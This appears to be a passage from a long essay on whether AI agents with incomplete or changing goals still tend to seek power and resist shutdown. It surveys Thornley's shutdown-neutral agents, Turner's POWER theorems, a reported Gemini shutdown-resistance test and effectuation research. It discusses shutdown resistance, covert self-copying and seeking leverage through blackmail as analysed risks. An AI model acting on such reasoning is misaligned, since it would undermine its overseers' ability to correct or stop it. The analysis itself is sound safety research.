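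A critic might still worry that the rule, though meant to protect incomplete preferences, might after enough choices make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. For example, after swapping the good cradle for the violin, the agent will always refuse the scratched cradle, just as it would if it preferred the violin.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows what choices it will face. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and an observer can then predict that it will eat hay. That doesn't mean the mule preferred hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

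Surprises are harder to deal with. If the agent discovers new choices only among outcomes it already knew about, it can still choose freely between the ones that were acceptable at the start. If new outcomes appear, it may have to favour one side of a gap, but there is a limit to how often this happens. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as cradles and violins, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. If its preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, including the best cradle and the best violin.

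John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, he argued, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that an agent offered A, B, and a better version of A may take B today and the better A the next time it faces the same choice, which no single strict ranking explains. Both descriptions seem accurate, but Petersen's is more informative about an agent that makes many separate choices, and Wentworth's about an agent carrying out one long plan.

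### Why an agent might fill its own gaps

Wentworth has a more direct argument that incomplete preferences will not last, reversing a position he had taken four years earlier. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, the members are called David and John, and they have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

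| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza, and strangers occasionally offer to swap it for another. They act as a committee that accepts a swap only if both of them prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both, so the committee has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. John blocks every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks every swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

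Both could gain from a contract in which John allows some swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David allows some from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni 10 per cent of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones, and that the incentive disappears only once a utility function can represent its preferences.

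Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule. If an agent foresees that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make both swaps without a contract, because pepperoni is better than mushroom on both sets of utilities. If it does not foresee this, it will not notice the loss and has no motive to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might complete the agent's preferences, but the coherence argument was supposed to show that the agent would do this itself.

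Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent rarely knows which offers it will get. Thornley thinks agents can handle this by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent will be offered pepperoni, and it will always accept that offer, then taking anchovy now amounts to an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. The agent can compare that lottery with mushroom, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

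Committing to one side of a gap does not always help short-sighted agents either. Thornley imagines one that chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, unknown to the agent, choosing B would have led to a better version of A, so choosing A is a mistake. The other half of the time, the roles of A and B are reversed. The chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation comes up 60 per cent of the time, always choosing B lowers the chance to 0.4, but no commitment can lower it further.

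Thornley concedes to Wentworth that the goal-preservation argument gives an agent a reason to keep a preference for x over y, but no reason to keep a gap between x and y, since an agent with that gap already finds it acceptable to choose x every time. So even if no money pump forces an agent to give up its incomplete preferences, it may still lose them because it does not mind losing them.

### A utility function drawn by lot

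A commenter on Thornley's essay proposed a weaker result that might hold without completeness. Under this result, the agent behaves as if it drew a utility function at random before a game and kept to it throughout. It prefers A to B if every function it could have drawn ranks A higher, and it has a gap between them if the functions disagree. Thornley thought this sounded right and roughly matched an existing theorem.

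The idea fits the cradle agent well. Suppose one function in the draw gives the good cradle 10, the scratched cradle 9 and the violin 5, and another gives them 6, 5 and 10 respectively. The agent ends up with the good cradle if it draws the first function and the violin if it draws the second. It never ends up with the scratched cradle when it could have had the good one.

In other cases, Thornley's rule allows choices that an agent that had drawn one of the functions would not make. Suppose one function gives a cradle 10, a violin 0 and a stool 4, and the other gives them 0, 10 and 4. The rule allows the agent to choose the stool because neither the cradle nor the violin beats it on both functions, but an agent that had drawn the first function would choose the cradle, and one that had drawn the second would choose the violin. Tossing a coin between the cradle and the violin would give an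 expected 5 on both functions, which does beat the stool. The result therefore looks more plausible if the agent can always choose such gambles.

An agent like this has a fixed goal while the game lasts, so the usual reasons to gather resources and stay switched on apply once it has made the draw. The longer the game, the further ahead those reasons apply. An agent that draws once in its lifetime is hard to tell apart from an ordinary maximiser, but one that draws every morning has only the lasting goals that all its possible functions share.

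### Agents with gaps by design

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to make agents that do not resist shutdown. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has "preferences only between same-length trajectories". It might prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but it never prefers a ten-step life to a twenty-step one, or the reverse, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley defines lacking a preference between two trajectories as choosing between them at random.

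In practice, a POST-agent's actions only change how likely each trajectory length is. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who is equally happy with every ice cream flavour on a prize wheel will not bribe the seller to bias the spin. It follows that a POST-agent will not give anything up to change when it shuts down, so it should not resist shutdown at random.

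In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows it, it makes one paperclip immediately and then has a 10 per cent chance of staying on for another step and making two more. If it resists, it makes none immediately but has a 90 per cent chance of staying on and making two. The expected totals are

Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2
Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

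An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The POST-agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none if its life is short, and three instead of two if its life is long, so it allows shutdown.

Rejecting an option because it leaves you worse off in each possible outcome is often a mistake. Paying someone $10 to protect your car leaves you $10 worse off whether or not the windscreen survives, but paying still makes sense if it prevents the damage. The car owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a broken one, whereas the POST-agent does not prefer a long life with two paperclips to a short life with one.

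Thornley proposes training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while preventing them from remembering their earlier choices, so that they learn to choose at random. The method worked well when Thornley and colleagues tried it on simple reinforcement-learning agents. The guarantee against resistance also assumes that resisting always requires the agent to give something up.

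Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST-agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It acts like a person who is certain that they cannot affect when they will die. Its preferences are complete in deployment, because all its actual choices are between lotteries over the same possible lengths of life. Gaps in its preferences therefore remove one instrumental goal, survival, from an agent that is otherwise a maximiser. A POST-agent that wants paperclips would still have reason to acquire wire, because more wire means more paperclips whether its life is short or long.

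## The view that power is useful whatever the goal

Wire is useful to an agent whether it wants paperclips, fences or birdcages. If power is likewise useful whatever the goal, perhaps the argument that agents will seek it also applies to agents whose goals change. Several theorems support the prediction that agents with unknown goals will tend to seek power, but they all concern agents that keep one goal from start to finish. Applying them to agents whose goals change requires a further argument.

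### The POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorems of this kind. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, which consists of:

- a finite set S of states the world can be in
- a finite set A of actions the agent can take
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action
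- a reward function R, which gives each state a number
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its full value.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An optimal policy assigns an action to every state so that the agent collects as much discounted reward as possible.

Turner and colleagues leave the reward function open and ask how well an agent could do from a given state on average, across many reward functions. Their measure is

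POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's starting state, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions. V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, which is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy could achieve from s onwards under the reward function R. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. E_{R∼D} is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probability under D. The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. A reward of 1 on every later step has a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor turns it back into 1.

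Suppose the workshop agent can let its owner switch it off, or it can stay on and turn the workshop into a chair factory, a boatyard or a toy shop. All four outcomes are permanent, and the reward for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Once the agent is off, it gets the same reward on every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. While the agent is on with all three choices open, it can pick the one with the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so this state has a POWER of 3/4. Once the agent has committed to chairs, its POWER drops to 1/2, the same as in the off state, because it has no choices left.

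These numbers depend on D. If D put all its weight on a reward function that assigns a reward of 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, the off state would have the most POWER.

### Why most reward functions favour more options

One state offers at least as many options as another if, after swapping the labels of some states, the agent can do everything from the first that it could do from the second. Turner and colleagues prove two main theorems about such states:

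1. A state that offers at least as many options as another has at least as much POWER, for most distributions over reward functions.
2. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach any other way. If one part offers at least as many options as the other, the action leading there is at least as likely to be optimal, for most distributions.

"Most" here means most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the outcomes. For example, the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four workshop outcomes in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, so an agent that cares only about its long-run reward lets itself be switched off in those six and stays on in the other 18. Independent random rewards also favour staying on three times in four, because each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward.

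The proof swaps rewards between outcomes. If an arrangement of rewards makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the chair factory gives a different arrangement in which the agent stays on. Every arrangement that favours the smaller set of options can be paired in this way with one that favours the larger set, so at most half of the arrangements favour the smaller set.

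Turner and colleagues extend the reasoning to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. For any given permanent state, most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to end up somewhere else. A robot can pass through the middle of a room without settling there, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, most reward functions over the game's states favour escaping a nearby ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

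More POWER is not always better for most reward functions, because POWER is an average that a few reward functions with a lot to gain can raise. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking POWER would be a detour for most of the others. Their theorems also assume a finite, fully observable environment and an agent that acts optimally.

Each agent in these theorems keeps one reward function for the whole run, so the 18 arrangements in the workshop example represent 18 possible agents, not one agent whose reward function changes. But the same average could also describe the prospects of an agent that learns its reward function only after arriving in s.

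### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. In the paper, p(X | θ) is the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its decision procedure has the setting θ. The setting could be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or a dial with six positions.

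Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, some rearrangement of that setting makes B more likely than A. If each setting that favours A has n such rearrangements, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the workshop, A contains only the off state and B contains the other three outcomes, so n is 3. The general result confirms a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that a larger set of options would produce a proportionally stronger tendency.

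Many different procedures are retargetable. An agent that always brings about the outcome it rates lowest also stays on in 18 of the 24 arrangements, because being off is the worst outcome in only six. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. If good enough means a utility of at least 5, two of the four outcomes qualify. The agent certainly stays on if being off doesn't qualify, and is equally likely to stay on or go off if it does, so going off is never the more likely result. An agent that always chooses to go off, whatever its setting, is not retargetable.

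Similar reasoning covers agents with preferential gaps, provided that they treat shutdown like any other outcome. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and picks at random among the outcomes that no other outcome beats on both. Averaged over every way of assigning the pairs of utilities to the four outcomes, the agent picks each outcome equally often, so it shuts down a quarter of the time. A POST-agent is different because its gaps are specifically between lives of different lengths, so swapping shutdown with another outcome would give it a different kind of preference.

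What the setting controls also matters. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it moves down. If the setting assigns rewards to actions and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many settings lead it to take another action as to move down, so the player dies under most settings. If the setting assigns rewards to final outcomes, the agent moves down under most settings, because the player can reach far more outcomes alive than dead. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on the agent caring about outcomes, and an agent with one of Shah's utility functions over actions may lack that tendency.

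Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. Developers want methods they can direct to many different tasks, which is close to what retargetability means. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward could not send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores further can learn to stay and collect a key when keys are worth more, or to fetch a sword from another room when swords are.

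This doesn't settle the matter for agents whose goals change, even though a change of goal is a kind of retargeting. As Turner and Tadepalli note, the tendency is a pattern across settings, and each run uses one setting throughout. An agent that alternates between caring about chairs and caring about boats uses only two settings, and both could be exceptions to the pattern.

### A new utility function every time

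The most direct argument that an AI system can seek power without lasting goals comes from an online discussion of a short Google DeepMind investigation into why the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in one test. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. Some readers found this reassuring, because a goal that the model picks up from its instructions disappears when the session ends. One commenter replied that this makes little difference to the risk. Suppose a capable AI system gets a different utility function each time it starts. Nearly all of these functions are easier to satisfy with more resources and without interruption, and the system can work this out afresh every time. It would then consistently seek power even though its final goals changed, without needing any memory of earlier sessions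 or sense of being the same agent. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a goal that directly conflicts with gaining power.

Another participant answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If developers can set the goal for each session, they can also add a constraint that takes priority over it, such as never taking an action that the agent's creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. An intrinsic goal that carried over between sessions might override such an instruction. This is a good reply if the agent reliably follows instructions, and in Google DeepMind's test the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. Even if the reply is right, however, an agent without such a constraint could be dangerous while the session lasts.

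The argument also assumes that the agent has a goal in every session. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, accepts that maximisers of simple utility functions would converge on the same means, but claims that most possible minds are not maximisers in the usual sense. Turner and Tadepalli's results weaken this objection because satisficers and even some random procedures show the same tendency. However, the results do not cover agents whose choices have no stable relation to outcomes.

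Even if every session's goal favours the same means, the effects may not add up over time. Suppose the workshop agent gets a new random utility function every morning and cares only about that day. It can make a chair, a boat or a toy, or switch itself off for good. Each morning it has a 3/4 chance of staying on, so the chance that it is still on after ten mornings is 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent. If it had kept its first utility function, the chance would be 75 per cent, because an agent that preferred making chairs to switching off on the first morning would still prefer that on the other nine.

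The effect is weaker when the agent has more things it could make. If it could make any of 1,000 things, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten mornings, but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 mornings.

Resources are different, because an agent that ignores its timber for a day still has the timber afterwards. But it needs a reason to get the timber. If deliveries take a week, an agent that cares only about its current goal never has reason to place an order when each goal lasts a day, but usually does when each lasts a year. The commenter's argument is therefore strongest for means that become useful before the goal changes, and a long session leaves time for many of those.

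### Random desires and small biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds much less convergence than Bostrom expected. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are picked at random once and then stay fixed. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act would give her more money or keep her alive, because her desires may count against having money or being alive. If there are more than two acts, she has a slight bias towards those that leave less to chance, but any act still has a real chance of being her favourite. With three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance, provided that her desires can distinguish the results of different acts.

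Sia's desires do favour keeping options open when she has later choices to make. Gallow imagines that she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and she must eventually take one, today's is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. The same kind of reasoning favours staying in the workshop. Gallow also finds that in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

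A bias towards having more choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More possible plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option, so if Sia picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger. Gallow also warns that Sia can be more likely to choose one option than any other and still be unlikely to choose it. The biases therefore give only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

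The prize game depends on Sia keeping the same desires until she makes her later choices. Suppose she cares only about which prize she ends up with, and knows that she will have new random desires every day. Waiting is then a lottery over the other nine prizes, because her future desires, rather than her present ones, will decide which one she takes. By Gallow's result for two acts, she is equally likely to prefer today's prize or the lottery, so she waits only half the time. If she does not foresee the change, she still waits nine times in ten. A Sia who wanted to satisfy whatever desires she had later could also have a strong reason to wait.

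### Options that power does not rank

Tarsney finds more truth in the idea of convergence. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more, an expected utility maximiser with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely to choose the first. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But few real choices are like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

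Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it makes a good one more likely, so it prefers the first position. An agent that is hard to please might give only one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. An observer therefore can't tell which position the agent is more likely to choose without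 knowing which kind of goal it is likely to have.

An agent is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, so the agent may accept large sacrifices or risks to reach it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence may therefore predict a good deal about an agent that could plausibly take control of the world, but rather little about one that has to live among many rivals.

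Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. Without that assumption, a position that strictly adds options can be worse. Suppose the workshop agent gives a chair a utility of 10 today and a boat 4, but knows that it will prefer boats tomorrow. If it has only enough timber for a chair, it will make a chair tomorrow, which is worth 10 by today's goal. If somebody adds enough free timber for a boat, it will make a boat instead, which is worth only 4 by today's goal. The agent therefore has reason today to refuse the extra timber, even though accepting it would only add options.

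### Counting goals and predicting agents

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about what an actual agent will do by counting reward functions. In his Dreamland Problem, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' second theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the workshop, for example, a Dreamland with nine states would contain the highest of twelve random rewards three times in four, so entering it would be optimal as often as staying on was before.

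If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sensible agent would see that one kind of sheep-counting is much like another, and value the states alike, we can no longer predict its choice by counting states, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown also relied on counting states. A defender could reply that chair factories and boatyards really are different, whereas the states in Dreamland differ only in name. This is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about which differences agents care about, and the theorems were meant to hold without one.

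Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranged reward functions are motivationally inert, meaning that they do not motivate the agent. An agent acts on the reward function it has, whatever it would have done with a different one. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values he gives these four acts would make him a criminal. But adding more crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one, because his values did not come from a random shuffle. An AI system's values would not either, since they would come from its training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions, though they think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

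The objection is weaker for an agent whose goals change, because it may actually come to have some of the other reward functions. Even so, it will have only the goals that its training, circumstances or users give it. A delivery robot that gets a new errand every hour might go through thousands of goals in a year and have little use for power in any of them. In Gallow's example of fetching a quart of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to gather resources would only slow the agent down. A system that took charge of a different company every year would have far fewer goals, but money would help with nearly all of them.

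## The view that agents who start from their means escape the argument

The usual argument for seeking resources starts from a shortfall. An agent wants to build a boat, which takes forty planks, and it has only ten, so it has reason to get thirty more. A means-first agent with ten planks would instead choose something it can build with ten, such as a bench, and so would have no shortfall. More planks would help with many other goals, but that gives the agent no reason to get them, because it has not adopted those goals.

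The best evidence that competent agents can work this way comes from research on people who start companies.

### Effectuation

In *Causation and Effectuation*, Sarasvathy (2001) contrasted two ways of building a business. Someone who reasons causally starts with a given effect and chooses among the means of producing it, while someone who reasons effectually starts with given means and chooses among the effects they could produce. A cook reasons causally when following a recipe and buying whatever is missing, and effectually when deciding what to make from what is already in the cupboards. A founder's means include their tastes, skills and friends as well as their money.

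*Questions worth asking for futures worth making* (Sarasvathy, 2023) describes the conditions that make it hard to plan from a set goal. The future may be unknowable, and founders may not know what they want or which information matters. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, for example, wanted to be a brewmaster, but the Indian beer industry did not welcome her. A chance introduction led to a request to source biopharmaceuticals from India. She turned it down at first, then agreed to start with enzymes, which she knew something about from brewing. The business became Biocon, a four-billion-dollar company.

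Sarasvathy credits the organisation theorist James March with the idea that people may not know what they want. March argued that people often discover their goals by acting. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, wrote about designing without final goals. His example was a painter whose first marks on the canvas suggest new aims. Simon thought that such designers should still care about their means. In his view, planners who cannot know what later generations will want should leave them plenty of alternatives and avoid irreversible commitments.

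### The think-aloud studies

In *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Sarasvathy analysed what 27 expert entrepreneurs said while thinking aloud about business problems. Over 63 per cent of them used effectual reasoning more than 75 per cent of the time.

In *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2009) compared 27 expert entrepreneurs with 37 MBA students. Each expert had founded a company, stayed with it for more than ten years and taken it public. The experts had started seven companies on average, while 87 per cent of the students had never started one. Everyone worked on the same imaginary product, a game about entrepreneurship. They first explained how they would find out about customers and competitors, then received market research and decided whom to sell to and how. A coder who did not know the hypotheses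 analysed the transcripts.

| | 27 experts | 37 students |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct markets the group identified | 28 | 12 |
| People who raised costs or available money | 24 (108 mentions) | 16 (27 mentions) |
| People who raised partnerships | 55% (21 mentions) | 10% (5 mentions) |
| People who discussed the venture as a whole | 21 (123 mentions) | 4 (5 mentions) |

About half the experts said outright that they did not believe the market research, compared with two or three of the students. One expert said he would learn about the market by trying to sell the product before making it. Both groups rarely mentioned gut feeling, so the experts were not simply replacing forecasts with intuition.

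These differences are large, but they are better evidence about planning than about unfixed goals. The researchers supplied the product, so participants did not have to decide what to make or what to value. The researchers judged whether participants started from their means by how often they drew on personal experience. The counts of remarks about money are also ambiguous. Dew and colleagues treat them as a sign that experts limit what they stake, but a person who wanted more money might mention it just as often.

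The comparison group is also a problem, because the experts were born 27 years earlier than the students on average, and age could explain some of the gap. Dew and colleagues also suspect that the students reasoned causally because business schools had taught them to. In *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with expert managers instead of students, a better match for experience.

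### How the principles change the demand for resources

"Bird in hand", one of Sarasvathy's five principles of effectuation, is to start from the means available. This removes the workshop agent's initial shortfall, but one may appear later. If the agent looks at its planks and decides to make a bench, it can finish the bench and stop, but if it decides to make as many benches as possible, it will soon run out of planks and want more. A means-first agent therefore avoids the ordinary argument for acquiring resources only if it picks goals that its means can complete. Even an agent making a single bench has a reason to stay switched on until it finishes.

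Under the affordable loss principle, effectual reasoners decide what they are willing to lose and look for a worthwhile project within that limit, whereas causal reasoners choose the project with the best expected return and then raise the resources for it. An effectual founder might put two years and a small part of their savings into an idea without first asking whether it will pay more than their present job.

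Suppose the workshop agent has 100 boards and two possible orders, each with a 50% chance that the customer pays. The large order uses 80 boards and pays 240 boards, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 240 − 80 = 40 boards. The small order uses 10 boards and pays 30 boards, for an expected gain of 5. An agent that maximises its expected number of boards takes the large order, and would like more boards so that it could take several such orders. An agent willing to lose at most 15 boards takes the small order. Extra boards would not change its choice if its limit stayed at 15.

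However, the limit may not stay there. If the agent is willing to lose 15 per cent of its stock, it could accept the large order once it had 534 boards. An agent with more stock would then take on bigger projects, even if it had not built up its stock for that purpose.

Affordable loss also restricts bids for absolute power, the most dangerous kind of power-seeking. Unlike Tarsney's expected utility maximisers, an agent that follows the principle would refuse any such bid if it could lose more than its limit. But the principle allows bids that risk little. For example, an agent could copy itself to another computer if this took almost no resources and it had little to lose if someone noticed. The principle also limits only the agent's own losses, and the people around it might have much more to lose.

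The "crazy quilt" principle is to build the venture with whoever chooses to commit to it, and to let their commitments shape its goals. Sarasvathy argues that for any resource a founder needs, there is probably somebody else who has it and could bear to lose it. If the workshop agent has timber and a sailmaker offers cloth on condition that they build a boat together, the agent can use the cloth without owning it, and in return the sailmaker gets a say in what they make.

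An agent that has not settled on a goal loses much less by letting partners help choose one than an agent that already knows what it wants to build. Causal founders, who start from a goal, try to give up as little ownership as possible, partly because partners may want to take the company in another direction. Sharing the choice of goal is probably the most promising feature of effectuation for anyone worried about artificial agents, because people could influence an agent's goals by deciding whether to contribute. This works only if the agent needs contributions that people are free to withhold and gets them without deception or pressure.

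Under the "lemonade" principle, effectual founders treat surprises as material for new goals. A planner who has promised a customer an oak table may keep spare oak in case a board splits. An effectual woodworker could make two stools from the split board instead, so she needs less spare oak. Dew and colleagues could not test this principle because nothing unexpected happened in their task.

The remaining principle, "pilot in the plane", is to rely on what one can control rather than on forecasts. It could reduce the demand for resources if it means working with what one already controls. It could also increase that demand, because someone who can't predict what others will do might try to gain control over them.

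### Flexibility and the frame problem

Heylighen makes a broader, biological argument against instrumental convergence. Evolution gave organisms many separate mechanisms that reject bad actions before those actions can kill them. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating the berry's effect on its chances of survival. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors. They do not add up to a single utility function and they often conflict, which he considers an advantage. For example, when a twig cracks, fear can override an animal's hunger and make it run away.

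Heylighen argues that an agent cannot both have one rigid goal that determines all its decisions and be flexible enough to deal with whatever the world contains, as convergence scenarios assume. He thinks such an agent would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible consequences are relevant. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. An agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but lets in rust. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent agent needs many values to determine what it can ignore, and that no amount of computing power would make up for their absence.

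An agent can pursue one goal without trying to calculate everything, though this is a good objection to agents that do try. Chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. A paperclip-making agent could also use rules of thumb. If it can't foresee its obstacles, "get more money" is an attractive rule, because money can pay for dealing with both termites and rust. Limited foresight could therefore make general-purpose means more appealing.

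Humans are another difficulty for the argument, because they have the many conflicting values that Heylighen describes and yet, as he accepts, they compete for wealth, power and status. He explains this by natural selection, which favoured organisms that took resources from their rivals. He thinks AI systems lack this drive to compete because developers and users select them for being useful. If he is right, this selection is a reason to expect less power-seeking from AI, but it is a separate reason from having many flexible values, which did not stop humans from seeking power.

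Heylighen makes two concessions that fit this reading. He warns that agents selected for their ability to reproduce independently could evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. He also accepts that an AI system trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, though he expects that developers could train it to refuse. In the second case, the system would seek leverage over someone despite having no lasting goal of its own.

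### Control and background goals

Some of effectuation researchers' examples look a lot like acquiring power before choosing a goal. Dew and colleagues imagine a fashion designer who signs exclusive contracts with large clothing distributors and only then works out with them what clothes to design. A causal designer would forecast next season's fashions, design the clothes and then look for distributors. The effectual designer has less of a plan but gains control of the shops sooner. In *Effectuation*, Sarasvathy (2024) describes the approach as turning control itself into strategy.

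Effectual founders also build up their means as they go. In *Effectuation as Ineffectual?*, the most detailed critique of the theory, Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) describe a loop in which founders act, see what happens, and update their means, partners and aspirations before acting again. A successful round leaves them with more money, knowledge and contacts for the next. Arend and colleagues also report that effectual founders choose paths that leave more actions open later. If so, they value options before they know what the options are for. This is close to what the instrumental convergence argument predicts, though it doesn't settle whether an undecided agent is right to value them.

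A defender could answer that gaining means as a by-product is different from seeking them. The workshop agent might sell its finished bench and end up with more money, without having made the bench for the money. The difference matters for prediction, because an agent that gains resources only as a by-product would not give up a project it likes for a more profitable one, or resist when someone took its surplus. The designer's exclusive contracts are harder to explain this way, because the designer seeks them first.

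A deeper objection is that the founder's final goal may be fixed. In Sarasvathy's original account, founders begin with what she calls a generalized end goal, such as building a successful business of their own. They may be flexible only about instrumental goals, such as the product and the market. An agent that only ever wanted to get rich could be perfectly effectual, and the instrumental convergence argument would still apply to it.

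Effectuation theory gives this reply some support, since founders update their aspirations too. Someone who sets out to get rich might come to care about the craft or their partners. But something must guide the choice among the goals their means allow. Effectuation researchers count the founder's tastes and traits among the means, and regard them as relatively unalterable. If the workshop agent always picks the most beautiful thing it could make from its stock, it has a lasting standard, and a larger stock would usually let it meet that standard better. It escapes the argument more convincingly if it accepts the first project that seems worth doing, or if its standard changes with its materials.

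### How far to trust the human evidence

Researchers also dispute whether effectuation describes well how people start companies. Arend and colleagues object that Sarasvathy's original study had a small sample, no comparison group and a hypothetical company. They cite evidence that new ventures almost always begin with a goal or vision, and that planning helps young companies survive. They also find that the theory leaves out competitors. This omission is important here because a rival buying up all the timber gives even an agent who starts from their means a reason to buy some.

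Their most relevant complaint is about what happens when a founder has more means. One could argue that having more means improves the chance of success, or reduces it by making the founder less inventive. Effectuation might even stop applying once the founder has enough. Sarasvathy developed the theory for people with few resources, so these founders' modest demands may reflect what they could get. It is risky to infer that a well-funded agent would be equally modest.

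In *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)* (2016), proponents of effectuation describe the earlier paper as a positivist critique of a pragmatist theory. Roughly, they think their critics judged a practical way of acting by standards meant for theories that state general laws. That may be a fair defence of effectuation as something to teach founders, but it is less helpful for predicting what agents will do, because prediction requires the kind of testable claims that Arend and colleagues asked for.

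The link with performance is also uncertain. Read and colleagues' meta-analysis of studies of new ventures found a broadly positive relationship between effectual principles and performance. Most of those studies were not designed to measure effectuation, so the researchers had to match existing measures to the principles. For instance, a measure of a founder's experience or contacts can stand for starting from one's means, but a causal planner with more experience and better contacts would probably do better too.

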